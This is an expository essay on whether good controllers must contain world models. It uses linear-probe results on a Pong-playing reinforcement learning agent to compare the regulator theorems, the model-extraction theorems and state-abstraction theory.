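# High-performing reinforcement learning agents with weakly decodable environment state

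## The claim that good controllers model their world, and what could count against it

According to an old claim in control theory, cybernetics and artificial intelligence, anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. The claim would apply to thermostats, pilots, brains and game-playing programs. If it is true, an outsider can infer from good performance alone that a controller contains such a model. Researchers have proved several theorems that resemble the claim, but they have also built controllers that perform well with no obvious model.

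One program that looks like such a controller plays Pong, a table-tennis video game in which each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball and the first to 21 points wins. Its average result was 21 points to nil, the best possible. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) tried to read the positions of the ball and paddles, the score and other details of the game from the numbers inside the program's network. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they managed 0.09 on average, while an untrained network with random weights gave 0.10. They called the result preliminary, but it is still odd that their method could recover almost nothing about the game from a program that played it perfectly.

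### What the agent receives and how it learns

The Pong program is a reinforcement learning agent, meaning it learned by trial and error from the score. At each step it receives a picture of the screen, called the observation, and picks a joystick action. The game then produces the next picture and sometimes a point won or lost. The state is the full set of facts about the environment at a given moment that determine what can happen next. In an Atari game, the console's 128 bytes of memory hold the important facts, such as the ball's coordinates.

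The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed, and its goal if it has one, to an action. In this network, an encoder first turns the observation into a vector of 256 internal features, and a single linear layer then turns those features into a preference for each action.

Training starts from random weights and uses no labels for the ball's position. As the agent plays, a second output of the network estimates how many more points it will score. When an action leads to more points than estimated, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that action more likely in similar positions. When it leads to fewer, the algorithm makes the action less likely. These adjustments also change the encoder, so after 50 million steps its features are whatever happened to help the score.

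A single picture of Pong leaves something out. The ball could be flying left or right, and the frame looks the same either way. A task like this, in which the current observation does not settle the state, is partially observed. Designers often get round the problem by showing the agent the last four frames together, as Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, does. Otherwise the agent may need memory, and the ideal thing to keep there is a belief state: the probability distribution over states given everything the agent has observed and done so far. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) gives the usual notation,

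$$b_t = p(s_t \mid h_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to then. After one frame of Pong, with nothing else to go on, the belief state might put half its weight on a ball flying left and half on a ball flying right. After the second frame nearly all the weight sits on one of them.

A classical result shows that an agent can act optimally by acting on its belief state. Much of the disagreement is about whether a good controller has to work this way. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that the classical result leaves this question open. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats an internal belief over possible states as a requirement for competent behaviour whenever the true state is hidden.

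### Reading one variable with a linear probe

Anand and colleagues read the agent's features with linear probes. Take one variable, the horizontal position of the ball. The console stores it in one byte, so it has 256 possible values. The researchers let the agent play and recorded, for each frame, the features and the true value of the byte. Then they froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier to get from the one to the other. For every possible value $v$ the classifier has a list of weights $w_v$ and a constant $c_v$, and it computes

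$$\text{score}(v) = w_v \cdot z + c_v,$$

where $z$ is the feature vector. The prediction is the value with the highest score. The probe can weight features and add them up, and that is all it can do. Each one trained on 35,000 frames and faced a test on 10,000 others. The grade is an F1 score, which combines how often the probe is right when it predicts a value with how many of that value's frames it catches.

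A probe's score is hard to interpret without something to compare it to. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. In the Atari work, the lowest baseline is to always guess the most common value in the training frames. An untrained network sets a higher baseline because random weights scramble an image without erasing its information, and Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal from random features. For an upper reference point, researchers can train the encoder and the probe together on the true values, which gives a rough estimate of how much of the variable this kind of network could extract from the screen. Calling a variable "decodable" from an agent's features therefore means that a particular kind of probe, on particular data, beats a particular baseline, and changing any of these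 can change the conclusion.

### State representations and world models

If a probe does recover the ball's position, the agent has a state representation, meaning internal features that carry information about the current state. That is not enough for a world model, which *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines as an approximation $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$, with bounded error, of the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each next state $s'$. In chess, a photograph of the board is a state representation without the rules, while the rulebook is closer to a world model but doesn't show where the pieces are in a particular game.

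Networks that learn Pong can represent the ball's position linearly. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports probes of IRIS and DIAMOND, two systems that learn to simulate Atari games. In Pong, a linear probe accounted for 97 percent of the variance in ball position in IRIS and 98 percent in DIAMOND, though these figures are not comparable with an F1 score. But training a simulator directly penalizes it for putting the ball in the wrong place, whereas the Pong agent was trained on points. IRIS and DIAMOND are world models because they make predictions; the probe results alone would show only a state representation.

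### One slogan, three claims

"A good controller contains a model" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

The interpretive claim is the easiest to satisfy. It holds that an observer can consistently describe every successful controller as having beliefs about its environment. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of it. The observer labels each internal state of the agent with a set of environment states, meaning "the agent believes the world is in one of these". The labelling is consistent if, after any action and any sensor reading, the new label includes every environment state that a careful reasoner, starting from the old label, could not rule out. Such a labelling exists for every agent that can keep things within a set of good states, including a doorstop. A doorstop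 has only one internal state, so its label never changes, and its "belief" is just that things are as they should be. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model may be trivial, and they use this to explain why some robots appear to manage without one.

The extraction claim, that someone can recover the environment's transition probabilities from a competent agent's policy, has more content. Richens and colleagues proved it for agents that take a goal as an input. The experimenter gives the agent either-or goals, observes which option it pursues, and infers the probabilities from many such choices, without inspecting the network's internals. The agent must be reasonably reliable at multi-step goals and able to fully observe the environment's state. Richens and colleagues also proved that the policies of agents that optimize only for the next step need not reveal anything about the transition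 probabilities.

Probes bear on the encoding claim, that a competent agent's internal features carry the environment's state. Nayebi has the strongest recent result for this claim. Suppose two different histories end in the same observation, but some bet about the future is very likely to win after one and very likely to lose after the other. An agent whose memory is identical in both cases must bet badly in at least one. Low regret, meaning a small shortfall from the best achievable performance, therefore requires memory that distinguishes such histories. It does not require memory to preserve distinctions that no task tests, so the result is narrower than the claim that good controllers model their world. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) explains why this result needs its own theorem. Earlier proofs treat the agent as a mapping from a known task to a policy, and recover the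 model by querying that mapping. An agent that sees only its own trajectory has to hold the same information in memory.

### Present, readable, used

The word "carry" in the encoding claim is also ambiguous, because information can be present in the features without being linearly readable. Suppose that two features each take the value +1 or −1, and the variable of interest is whether they agree. The two features together determine the answer, but a linear probe gets at most three of the four combinations right. The combinations form the corners of a square, and no straight line separates the two agreeing corners from the other two. So a low probe score can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to extract it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

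Norton's experiments show how much this can matter in Pong. In some of these agents, the encoder kept its random starting weights throughout training, and only the layers after it learned. Five of them finished with scores between +16 and +20, where +21 is perfect. They received all their information about the ball through random features, so those features must have held enough for expert play. They learned slowly, however. By the time they were winning as many points as they lost, they had taken at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent whose encoder also learned. Missing information does not seem to have been the reason, since agents with a frozen encoder learned about as fast as ordinary ones once Norton subtracted the average screen from every frame. Norton's encoder puts out 3,136 numbers and receives four frames at a time, so these results don't settle what the perfect player's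 256 features contained. They do make it rash to read a score of 0.10 for an untrained network as "almost no information".

Information can also be decodable without affecting behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, overwriting the activity corresponding to the objects flipped the network's answer, although probes recovered little of the count from it. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from that activity, but overwriting it no longer changed the answer.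 A probe alone therefore cannot show that a network uses the information it encodes. Testing that requires changing the information inside the network and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

### Conant and Ashby against Brooks

This debate predates deep learning. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wrote that their theorem moved model-making "from optional to compulsory" for anyone designing a regulator. They also applied it to the brain, concluding that so far as a brain succeeds and is efficient as a regulator for survival, it must learn by forming models of its environment. They acknowledged that the theorem itself is weaker, since it allows for regulators that do equally well without being models, but they dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex".

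The roboticist Rodney Brooks took nearly the opposite view in a 1991 essay, "Intelligence without representation". Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again at any moment has little need to store a description of what it saw, and intelligent behaviour can come from tight loops between sensing and acting. Richens and colleagues grant that progress with agents that learn no explicit model has largely supported this view, but argue that the general agents among them must have learned a model implicitly. In a later passage, quoted in a historical study also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks remarks that critics often took him to reject representation of every kind. Brooks was objecting more narrowly to the objective world models of traditional AI, which contain separate objects, each tracked over time and matched one to one with a thing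 in the world. A robot whose features encoded the distance to the nearest wall, but nothing resembling a map, would fit both Brooks's view and a modest encoding claim.

### What a counterexample has to do

A theorem has the form "if A, then C", so a counterexample must satisfy A but not C. A system that doesn't satisfy A can't refute the theorem, however strange its internals are, though it may show why the theorem includes that assumption. Slogans have no such assumption, which makes them easier to refute but also easier to defend afterwards by adding one.

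The perfect Pong player could refute the encoding claim in its bare form, but not the interpretive or extraction claims. The interpretive claim is so weak that even a doorstop satisfies it. The extraction theorem applies only to agents competent at many goals, and this agent has a single built-in goal. The bare encoding claim is false if the agent plays perfectly and its features do not carry the state. However, the probe found only that the state is hardly decodable by linear means, which does not show that it is absent. To refute Nayebi's version, a critic would also have to show that the missing variable made a difference to what the agent ought to do.

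Researchers have come closer to closing these gaps by probing Atari agents across many games, and by building small tasks in which they know the hidden state exactly and can compare an agent's memory with the correct belief state. Some reactive policies, which have no memory and use only the current observation, score well. So do some open-loop policies, which ignore observations and issue a fixed or clock-driven sequence of actions. Other agents win by a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right action during training but doesn't make it right, and a small change to the game can expose this. Most of these agents learned one task each, so their failings are weak evidence about what AI systems of 2026 can do.

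## What the theorems assume and what they prove

The theorems that assume more about an agent also prove more. Some apply to anything that does a single job well, but the "model" they prove it has can be a constant. Others apply only to agents that can pursue a very large family of goals or cope with almost any change to their environment. An observer could work out a good deal about how the environment behaves from the behaviour of these agents. A program that has only played one Atari game meets few of the stronger conditions.

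### Predictable outcomes

Conant and Ashby studied regulators, a word they applied to an airport control tower, a cow's control of its blood temperature and a hunter aiming at a pheasant. The rest of the system is in some state $s$, the regulator takes an action $r$, and the two together fix an outcome $z$. Success could mean keeping the outcome within a set of good ones, or keeping some numerical error small. Conant and Ashby chose a third measure, the entropy of the outcome,

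$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\,\log_2 p(z_k),$$

which here gives, in bits, how unpredictable the outcome is. It is zero when the same outcome always occurs. They liked this measure because it also works for outcomes that one can only classify, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible outcome entropy chooses its action as a deterministic function of the state, $r = h(s)$. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes an action leading to outcome A and sometimes one leading to outcome B. Overall, A makes up 60 percent of outcomes and B the other 40, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the regulator favours A a little more in that state, so that the overall split becomes 70 to 30, the entropy falls to 0.88 bits, so the original regulator did not minimise entropy. All the actions that an entropy-minimising regulator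 takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It might still pick among them at random, but Conant and Ashby count this as needless complexity. Removing it leaves one action per state, which defines $h$. They call the regulator a model because its actions are then "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

Two things about this are easy to miss. The proof describes a regulator by the probability of each action given the state, so it takes for granted that the regulator can respond to the state itself. A regulator with poor sensors has no place in it. And a function can give the same answer for every input. Consider a greenhouse with a powerful heater that cuts out at 40 °C:

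| Action | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off | 5 °C | 15 °C | 25 °C |
| Heater on full | 40 °C | 40 °C | 40 °C |

If the three kinds of day are equally common, leaving the heater off produces three equally likely temperatures and an entropy of 1.58 bits. Running it at full power produces 40 °C every time and an entropy of zero. No other strategy gets to zero, so the best regulator has $h(s) = \text{full}$ for every $s$. It is a model of the weather by the theorem's standard, although a switch stuck in the "on" position would do the same. It also kills the plants, because entropy measures only how predictable the temperature is. If the heater cut out at 20 °C, the plants would be fine, but we still couldn't learn anything about the weather from the regulator.

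Richens and colleagues object to the theorem because they do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model, since such a policy could assign the same action to every state. Virgo and colleagues credit blog posts by John Baez (2016) and John Wentworth (2021) with noticing earlier that the theorem proves less than its title claims.

### Beliefs that an observer assigns

The theorem that Virgo and colleagues proved instead covers every good regulator, at the price of a weaker conclusion. They count a regulator as good if it can keep things within a set of good states indefinitely, from at least one starting point. More exactly, there must be a non-empty set $R$ of pairs $(x, y)$, with $x$ the agent's internal state and $y$ the environment's, such that every pair in $R$ is good and the dynamics never lead out of $R$. The observer then assigns the agent in state $x$ the belief

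$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\},$$

that is, "the environment is in one of the states that go with $x$ in $R$". Virgo and colleagues showed that these beliefs change consistently as new sensor readings arrive exactly when the dynamics never lead out of $R$.

A thermostat shows how little this may amount to. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The thermostat turns the heater on when the reading falls to 20 °C and off when it rises to 24 °C, so the room stays between those temperatures. The temperature is 20, 21, 22 or 23 degrees while the heater is on, and 21, 22, 23 or 24 while it is off. An observer may therefore say that a thermostat in the "on" setting believes the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and this belief is always true.

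Over the room's eight-minute cycle, someone who knows the thermostat's setting (heater on or off) can name the exact temperature 25 percent of the time, no more often than someone who knows nothing and always guesses 22. Knowing the setting does rule out one of the five temperatures, but the thermostat's internal state is still nearly useless for guessing the state of the environment. The thermostat regulates perfectly anyway because it can take a fresh reading every minute.

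Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that designers must build models, but Virgo and colleagues do not draw that conclusion from theirs. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, who has to eliminate suspects as clues come in and whose beliefs any sensible observer would take seriously. Their theorem applies to both and doesn't measure how much they differ. It also covers only deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, and they say that extending it to random ones is not obvious.

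### One game or many

A theorem has to assume a harder task to reach a conclusion about what is inside a regulator. One repair of Conant and Ashby's theorem does this by giving the regulator its information in two stages. The regulator first receives data $X$ about a hidden state $S$ and may keep only a summary $M$ of the data. Later it receives a second input $Y$, which determines how actions and states turn into payoffs. It then acts on $M$ and $Y$ alone.

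Suppose a forecaster studies the weather charts in the evening and leaves a note for a colleague, who is offered a ticket the next morning that pays £1 if it rains. If the ticket always costs 50p, the note only has to contain "buy" or "don't buy", but if the price could be anything, it has to contain the probability of rain. At 35p, the colleague should buy the ticket if the chance of rain is 40 percent but not if it is 30 percent, so a note that is the same in both cases will lead to the wrong decision in one of them.

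The set of games is rich enough if, for any two sets of data that imply different probabilities over the hidden states, the best actions differ between the two in at least one game. An optimal regulator's summary must then differ whenever those probabilities differ. If the summary also contains no unnecessary information, it will be the same whenever the probabilities are the same. The summary therefore corresponds one-to-one with the posterior $p(S \mid X)$, the probabilities of the states given the data, which is what a belief state contains.

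A one-to-one correspondence doesn't restrict how the summary encodes information, so a linear probe could fail on a summary that meets every condition of the theorem. This argument also depends on the variety of games. With a single fixed game, the condition normally fails, and the summary can keep only the information that determines that game's best action.

### Recovering probabilities from choices

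Richens and colleagues get the variety from goals. Their environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent observes the current state. The agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals such as "eventually reach this state and take that action" or "be in this state at the next step". A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also combine several alternative sequences, in which case the agent only has to satisfy one of them.

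The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate of $\delta$ if, on every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable. Where the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ must manage at least 40 percent. From the policy of such an agent one can compute an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

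$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Here $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ is the estimate, $n$ is the maximum goal depth the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is its failure rate. The bound tightens as $n$ increases and $\delta$ decreases.

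For a transition that happens half the time ($P = 0.5$) and an agent that handles goals of up to 51 sub-goals, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.10$ if the agent always does as well as possible. If it does only half as well, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/25}$, or about 0.14. So a rather unreliable agent reveals nearly as much about the transition as a perfect one, provided that it can attempt long goals.

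The experimenter obtains the estimate by setting goals that force the agent to bet on how often a transition succeeds. Suppose the agent is a robot pushing on a sticky door, and the experimenter wants to know how often a push gets it through. To meet the goal, the robot must either press the left button now and then get through the door at most $k$ times in 25 pushes, or press the right button now and then get through more than $k$ times. This takes 51 sub-goals, one for the button and two for each push (one for returning to the door and pushing, and one for the result). The robot cannot influence how the pushes turn out, so its only decision is which button to press.

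When $k$ is 0, "more than $k$" is almost certain, and a competent agent presses the right button. When $k$ is 25, "more than $k$" is impossible, and it presses the left one. It switches somewhere in between, near the expected number of successes. If the door opens half the time, a perfect agent switches at 12 or 13, and dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ may take the worse side of the bet as long as that side is at least half as likely as the better one. It could therefore switch anywhere from 11 to 14, which gives estimates from 0.44 to 0.56. The errors are at most 0.02 and 0.06, well within the respective worst-case bounds of 0.10 and 0.14.

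The guarantee is much weaker in relative terms for rare transitions. For a transition with probability 0.01, the same perfect agent with $n = 51$ gives an error bound of about 0.02, twice the probability itself. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited goals may contain no information about unlikely transitions.

They also tried the method on a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals at a depth setting of 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked fairly well. However, these agents were built around explicit models learned from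 the random experience. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover a model through the policy alone, but the claim that an agent without an explicit model would also have one rests only on the theorem.

### What extraction leaves open

The theorem is about the agent's whole policy, including its responses to many different goals. Richens and colleagues point out that the policy depends on the network's activations, so a capable general agent must encode the model in them somewhere. But the experimenter recovers the model by comparing the agent's answers to dozens of goals for each transition, and nothing in the proof implies that a linear probe will find it in the features computed for one frame and one goal. The theorem also assumes that the agent receives the full state as input, and its conclusion is about what the state will do next, so it doesn't show whether features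 carry the current state. Richens and colleagues also caution that the theorem shows that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Their second theorem deals with agents that have only immediate goals, of the form "be in one of these states at the next step". A perfect agent of this kind takes whichever action is most likely to get it there, so an observer can tell from its choices which action is best but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues show that the observer cannot narrow down any transition probability from the range 0 to 1. This is because all actions might have the same effects in every state. Every choice would then be equally good, so any behaviour would be compatible with any value of a given transition probability.

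This result concerns only what can be inferred from the policy. Such an agent doesn't need a model to pick the best action each time, but it could still have an excellent one and use it to do so. The result also doesn't cover the Pong player, which is rewarded for points that may come many steps after the action that earned them.

### Random policies and hidden states

Both assumptions that look least realistic, the deterministic policy and the fully visible state, turn out to be removable, though something changes in the process. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, first lets the agent choose at random. The failure rate must then stay below one half. An agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin for every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing. With $N$ attempts at the transition, which correspond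 to a depth of $2N+1$, the new bound is

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For the sticky door, with $P = 0.5$ and $N = 25$, this comes to about 0.18 when $\delta = 0$ and about 0.28 when $\delta = 0.4$. As $\delta$ approaches one half, $L$ grows without limit and the bound becomes uninformative. Randomness makes an agent's model harder to extract, but it doesn't remove the agent's need for one.

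Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The goals in the original proof list every possible order of successes and failures, which is a very long list even for 25 attempts. The simpler goals offer a choice between succeeding $r$ times in a row and failing $s$ times in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.8, seven successes in a row have a chance of 0.21 and a single failure has a chance of 0.20, so a perfect agent chooses the successes. Eight successes in a row have a chance of only 0.17, so the agent chooses the failure instead. This one switch shows that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.80 and 0.81.

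Cifuentes also proves, more surprisingly, that the same bound holds even if the agent's observations leave out part of the state. It would hold for an agent in a pitch-dark building where every room feels the same. This is because the goals still refer to the true state, as in "get through this door more than twelve times", and have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will come back to the door as often as it needs to, so wandering is an optimal way of carrying out either side of the bet, even though the agent may never find out that it has achieved the goal. The only skill the agent needs is knowing which side is more likely, and that requires the transition probability.

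Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this set-up. If the goals referred to observations instead of true states, the agent in the dark building could satisfy them without knowing anything about the building. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The theorem concerns what an agent must know about the environment's rules if it can answer questions about them. It doesn't show that the agent keeps track of where it is.

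### Memory under average performance

Nayebi drops worst-case guarantees and uses goals about observations, so this theorem is the closest to what probes measure. In each test, the agent bets for or against an event that may follow a fixed sequence of actions. Regret is the fraction by which the agent's chance of winning falls short of the best achievable. The theorem requires regret to be low only on average, over a stated mixture of tests and histories.

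An agent whose memory fails to distinguish two histories has to place the same bet, or the same mixture of bets, after both. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 after the first history and 0.2 after the second. An agent that always bets on the event does as well as possible after the first, but after the second it wins only 20 percent of the time, where 80 percent was possible. Its regret is 0 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, an average of 0.375. Tossing a coin wins half the time in both cases and gives the same average regret, and no other mixture does better. If pairs like this, tested with bets that depend on the difference between the histories, make up a tenth of the evaluation, the agent's average regret must be at least 0.0375. An agent with a lower average regret must distinguish at least some of these histories.

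The evaluation must therefore include some bets that clearly favour one side and some that clearly favour the other. Otherwise an agent could do well by always betting the same way, just as the constant heater does well by always taking the same action.

An agent choosing whether to bet for or against an event needs to know only whether the event's probability is above one half, so it makes the same choice at 0.6 as at 0.9. Nayebi shows that even a perfect agent's choices on such simple bets do not, in general, determine the probabilities. To recover them, the experimenter has to offer alternatives to betting on the event, such as a lottery ticket with a 35 percent chance of winning, and see which the agent prefers. With a perfect agent and ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

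Another result is that if two agents do nearly perfectly on the same tests and keep only the distinctions those tests require, their memories must be the same up to an invertible recoding. A linear probe might therefore succeed on one agent and fail on the other.

### Changes to the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, keep the goal fixed and change the environment. For example, a program might predict from a patient's temperature whether the patient has a certain disease. Fever and disease go together in the training records, but we can't tell from the records alone whether the disease causes the fever or the reverse. A nurse then gives every patient a drug that brings their temperature down to normal. If the disease causes the fever, the patients are as likely to be ill as before, and the program should ignore their temperature and go by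 how common the disease is. If the fever causes the disease, fewer of them will be ill. To predict well after a change like this, the program must respond in the way that fits the true causal direction, so we can infer that direction from its predictions.

The theorem generalises this. It considers "local" changes, which alter a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as fixing, shifting or reversing it, and random mixtures of such changes. Given an optimal policy for each of these changes, one can work out which variables directly influence which (the causal graph) and the associated probabilities, for all variables that influence the payoff. If the policies have small regret, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missed. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find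 good policies after such changes.

One exception is a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but not its average. The best decision would never depend on that variable, so the policies would contain no information about it. Richens and Everitt regard such cases as finely tuned and exclude them by stating the theorem for "almost all" environments.

A much larger exclusion comes from the assumption that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its payoff. A program that predicts a diagnosis satisfies this assumption, because its prediction doesn't change whether the patient has the disease. An agent that acts in an environment over many steps violates it. In Pong, for example, moving the paddle changes where the ball goes, which determines the score. Richens and Everitt name Markov decision processes, the standard framework for reinforcement learning,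 as a case that their theorems leave out.

The two theorems by Richens and co-authors also concern agents that need different kinds of knowledge. They observe that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing how variables at the same moment affect each other. The agent needs only the transition probabilities, which don't determine those effects. Adapting to changes in the environment takes strictly more knowledge, so an agent that can achieve many goals may still fail when its environment is altered.

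### What an agent must do first

Each theorem applies only to agents that meet its conditions. The last column of this table is about an agent that has learned only Pong and plays it perfectly.

| Theorem | What the agent must do | What "model" then means | Does the Pong player qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Make the outcome as predictable as possible, without needless randomness, with access to the state | Actions are a function of the state, possibly a constant one | Roughly, if the outcome is the final score |
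| Virgo and colleagues | Stay within a good set of states from some starting point | An observer can assign it consistent beliefs, possibly trivial ones | Roughly, if "good" means that the opponent has no points |
| The repaired regulator theorem | Play optimally from the smallest adequate summary, whichever of many games comes up | The summary matches the belief state one to one | No, it has one game |
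| Richens and colleagues | Succeed nearly as often as possible on many multi-step goals, while seeing the full state | An observer can estimate the transition probabilities from its choices | No, it takes no goals |
| Cifuentes | The same, with a failure rate below one half; it may act at random and see only part of the state | The same, with a larger error | No, it takes no goals |
| Nayebi | Have low average regret on bets that separate histories | Its memory separates those histories | No, it places no bets |
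| Richens and Everitt | Have low regret after every local change, on a task where its decisions don't affect the environment | An observer can recover an approximate causal model | No, on both counts |

The Pong player meets the conditions of the two weakest theorems, or comes close. Its average result of 21 to nil is possible only if every game ended that way, so the final score had zero entropy. The opponent never scored, so play stayed within a set of states that one could fairly call good. But these theorems also cover a stuck heater switch and a doorstop, and they set no lower limit on how much of the ball's position a probe should find.

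The nontrivial theorems don't apply to the Pong player, because it has no input for a goal. An experimenter can't ask it to lose a point on purpose, or to hit the ball exactly three times and then let it pass, and so can't set up the bets from which the proofs extract a model. The player might still know Pong's dynamics thoroughly, but these theorems wouldn't explain why. Richens and colleagues mention agents that come much closer to meeting the assumptions, including several that accept goals in the formal language the theorems use and attempt new ones without further training. They also count following instructions as a kind of goal.

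Nayebi's argument comes closest to applying to the Pong player, because part of it holds without formal bets. If two histories end in the same frame but call for opposite paddle movements, a player that can't tell them apart will sometimes move the wrong way, and missing the ball loses a point. The movement takes the place of the bet. A perfect record is then good evidence that the player distinguishes such histories, whether by memory or by seeing several frames at once. But this reasoning covers only the distinctions that change the best move, and a probe for the exact value of every variable in the console's memory tests for much more.

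## What a competent policy may discard

Depending on the task, an optimal agent may need very little of the state. For example, suppose the state consists of three bits, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The environment redraws $x_1$ and $x_2$ at random at every step, while $x_3$ alternates between 0 and 1. The agent sees all three bits and answers 0 or 1. It earns $1 + x_2$ points if its answer equals $x_1$ and nothing otherwise.

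The best policy is to copy the first bit, $x_1$, which requires no information about the other two. The second bit determines whether a correct answer earns one point or two, but it doesn't change which answer is correct. The third bit has no effect on the points.

### Which states an agent can merge

A state abstraction is a rule $\phi$ that gives some states the same features, so that anything working from the features treats those states as one. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted such rules into five types by what they preserve. Four of them matter here:

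| What the abstraction preserves | Two states may share features only if they have | Bits needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | the same reward for each action, and the same chance of moving to each group of merged states | $x_1$, $x_2$ |
| All optimal values | the same $Q^*(s,a)$ for every action $a$ | $x_1$, $x_2$ |
| The best action and its value | the same best action, and the same $Q^*$ for that action | $x_1$, $x_2$ |
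| The best action | the same best action | $x_1$ |

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. An optimal agent earns 1.5 points per step on average, so the rewards after the current step are worth 13.5 points. A wrong answer then has a value of 13.5, and a right one 14.5 or 15.5, depending on $x_2$. The values therefore depend on both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

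The condition on transitions is that, for every action $a$ and every group $G$ of merged states,

$$\sum_{s' \in G} P_{s_1 s'}(a) = \sum_{s' \in G} P_{s_2 s'}(a).$$

If we drop $x_3$, there are four groups, one for each combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the next state falls in each of them with probability 1/4 whatever the agent does. The condition therefore holds, so even a model of the dynamics that matter for reward can omit $x_3$, and all three bits are needed only to represent the full state.

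Each type in the table implies the ones below it. States with the same rewards and transitions have the same values, and states with the same values have the same best action at the same value. The reverse implications do not hold. For example, with the 0.9 discount, a state that gives 9 points immediately has the same value as one that gives 10 points a step later, although their rewards differ. Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* gives a small grid world that distinguishes the other types. Preserving all the values there requires the horizontal position, the vertical position and a colour. The colour affects only the reward for an action that is never the best choice, so the best action and its value depend only on position. The best action alone depends only on the horizontal position.

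### Perfect play and a mean probe score of 67 percent

Suppose the agent's features contain only $x_1$. A probe for $x_1$ is right 100 percent of the time, while probes for $x_2$ and $x_3$ have chance accuracy, 50 percent. Mean probe accuracy is 67 percent, even though the agent has never made a mistake. A more powerful probe would not help, because the features contain no information about $x_2$ or $x_3$.

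An untrained network would probably get a higher probe score. If it turns the three bits into a few dozen random nonlinear features, a linear probe can almost always recover every bit from them. Training could therefore improve the agent's answers from random to perfect while lowering the mean probe score from 100 to 67 percent. The perfect Pong player's features also scored lower than random ones, and this example shows that such a result need not be a paradox.

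This refutes the bare encoding claim without any experiment. It does not contradict Nayebi's theorem, which covers only distinctions that affect the agent's bets. In a network whose last layer is linear, like the Pong player's, the agent's preferred action must still be linearly readable. A probe could always find that action, but it is not one of the variables in the console's memory.

### Features for acting and features for learning

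An agent may need more information about its state to learn a good policy than to carry one out. For example, a corridor might fork, with £1 in a room to the left and £10 in a room to the right. The best action in either room is to pick up the money, so features that preserve only the best action do not distinguish the rooms. Some learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, estimate the value of a move from the estimated value of the state it leads to. Both turns would then look equally good, and if the left-hand corridor were slightly shorter, the agent would settle on £1. Walsh and colleagues state more generally that Q-learning on features that preserve only the best action can end in a suboptimal policy, whereas features that preserve all the optimal values are safe. They add that methods that search directly for a good policy may still work. Such a method could compare the total winnings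 from whole runs and learn that turning right pays more.

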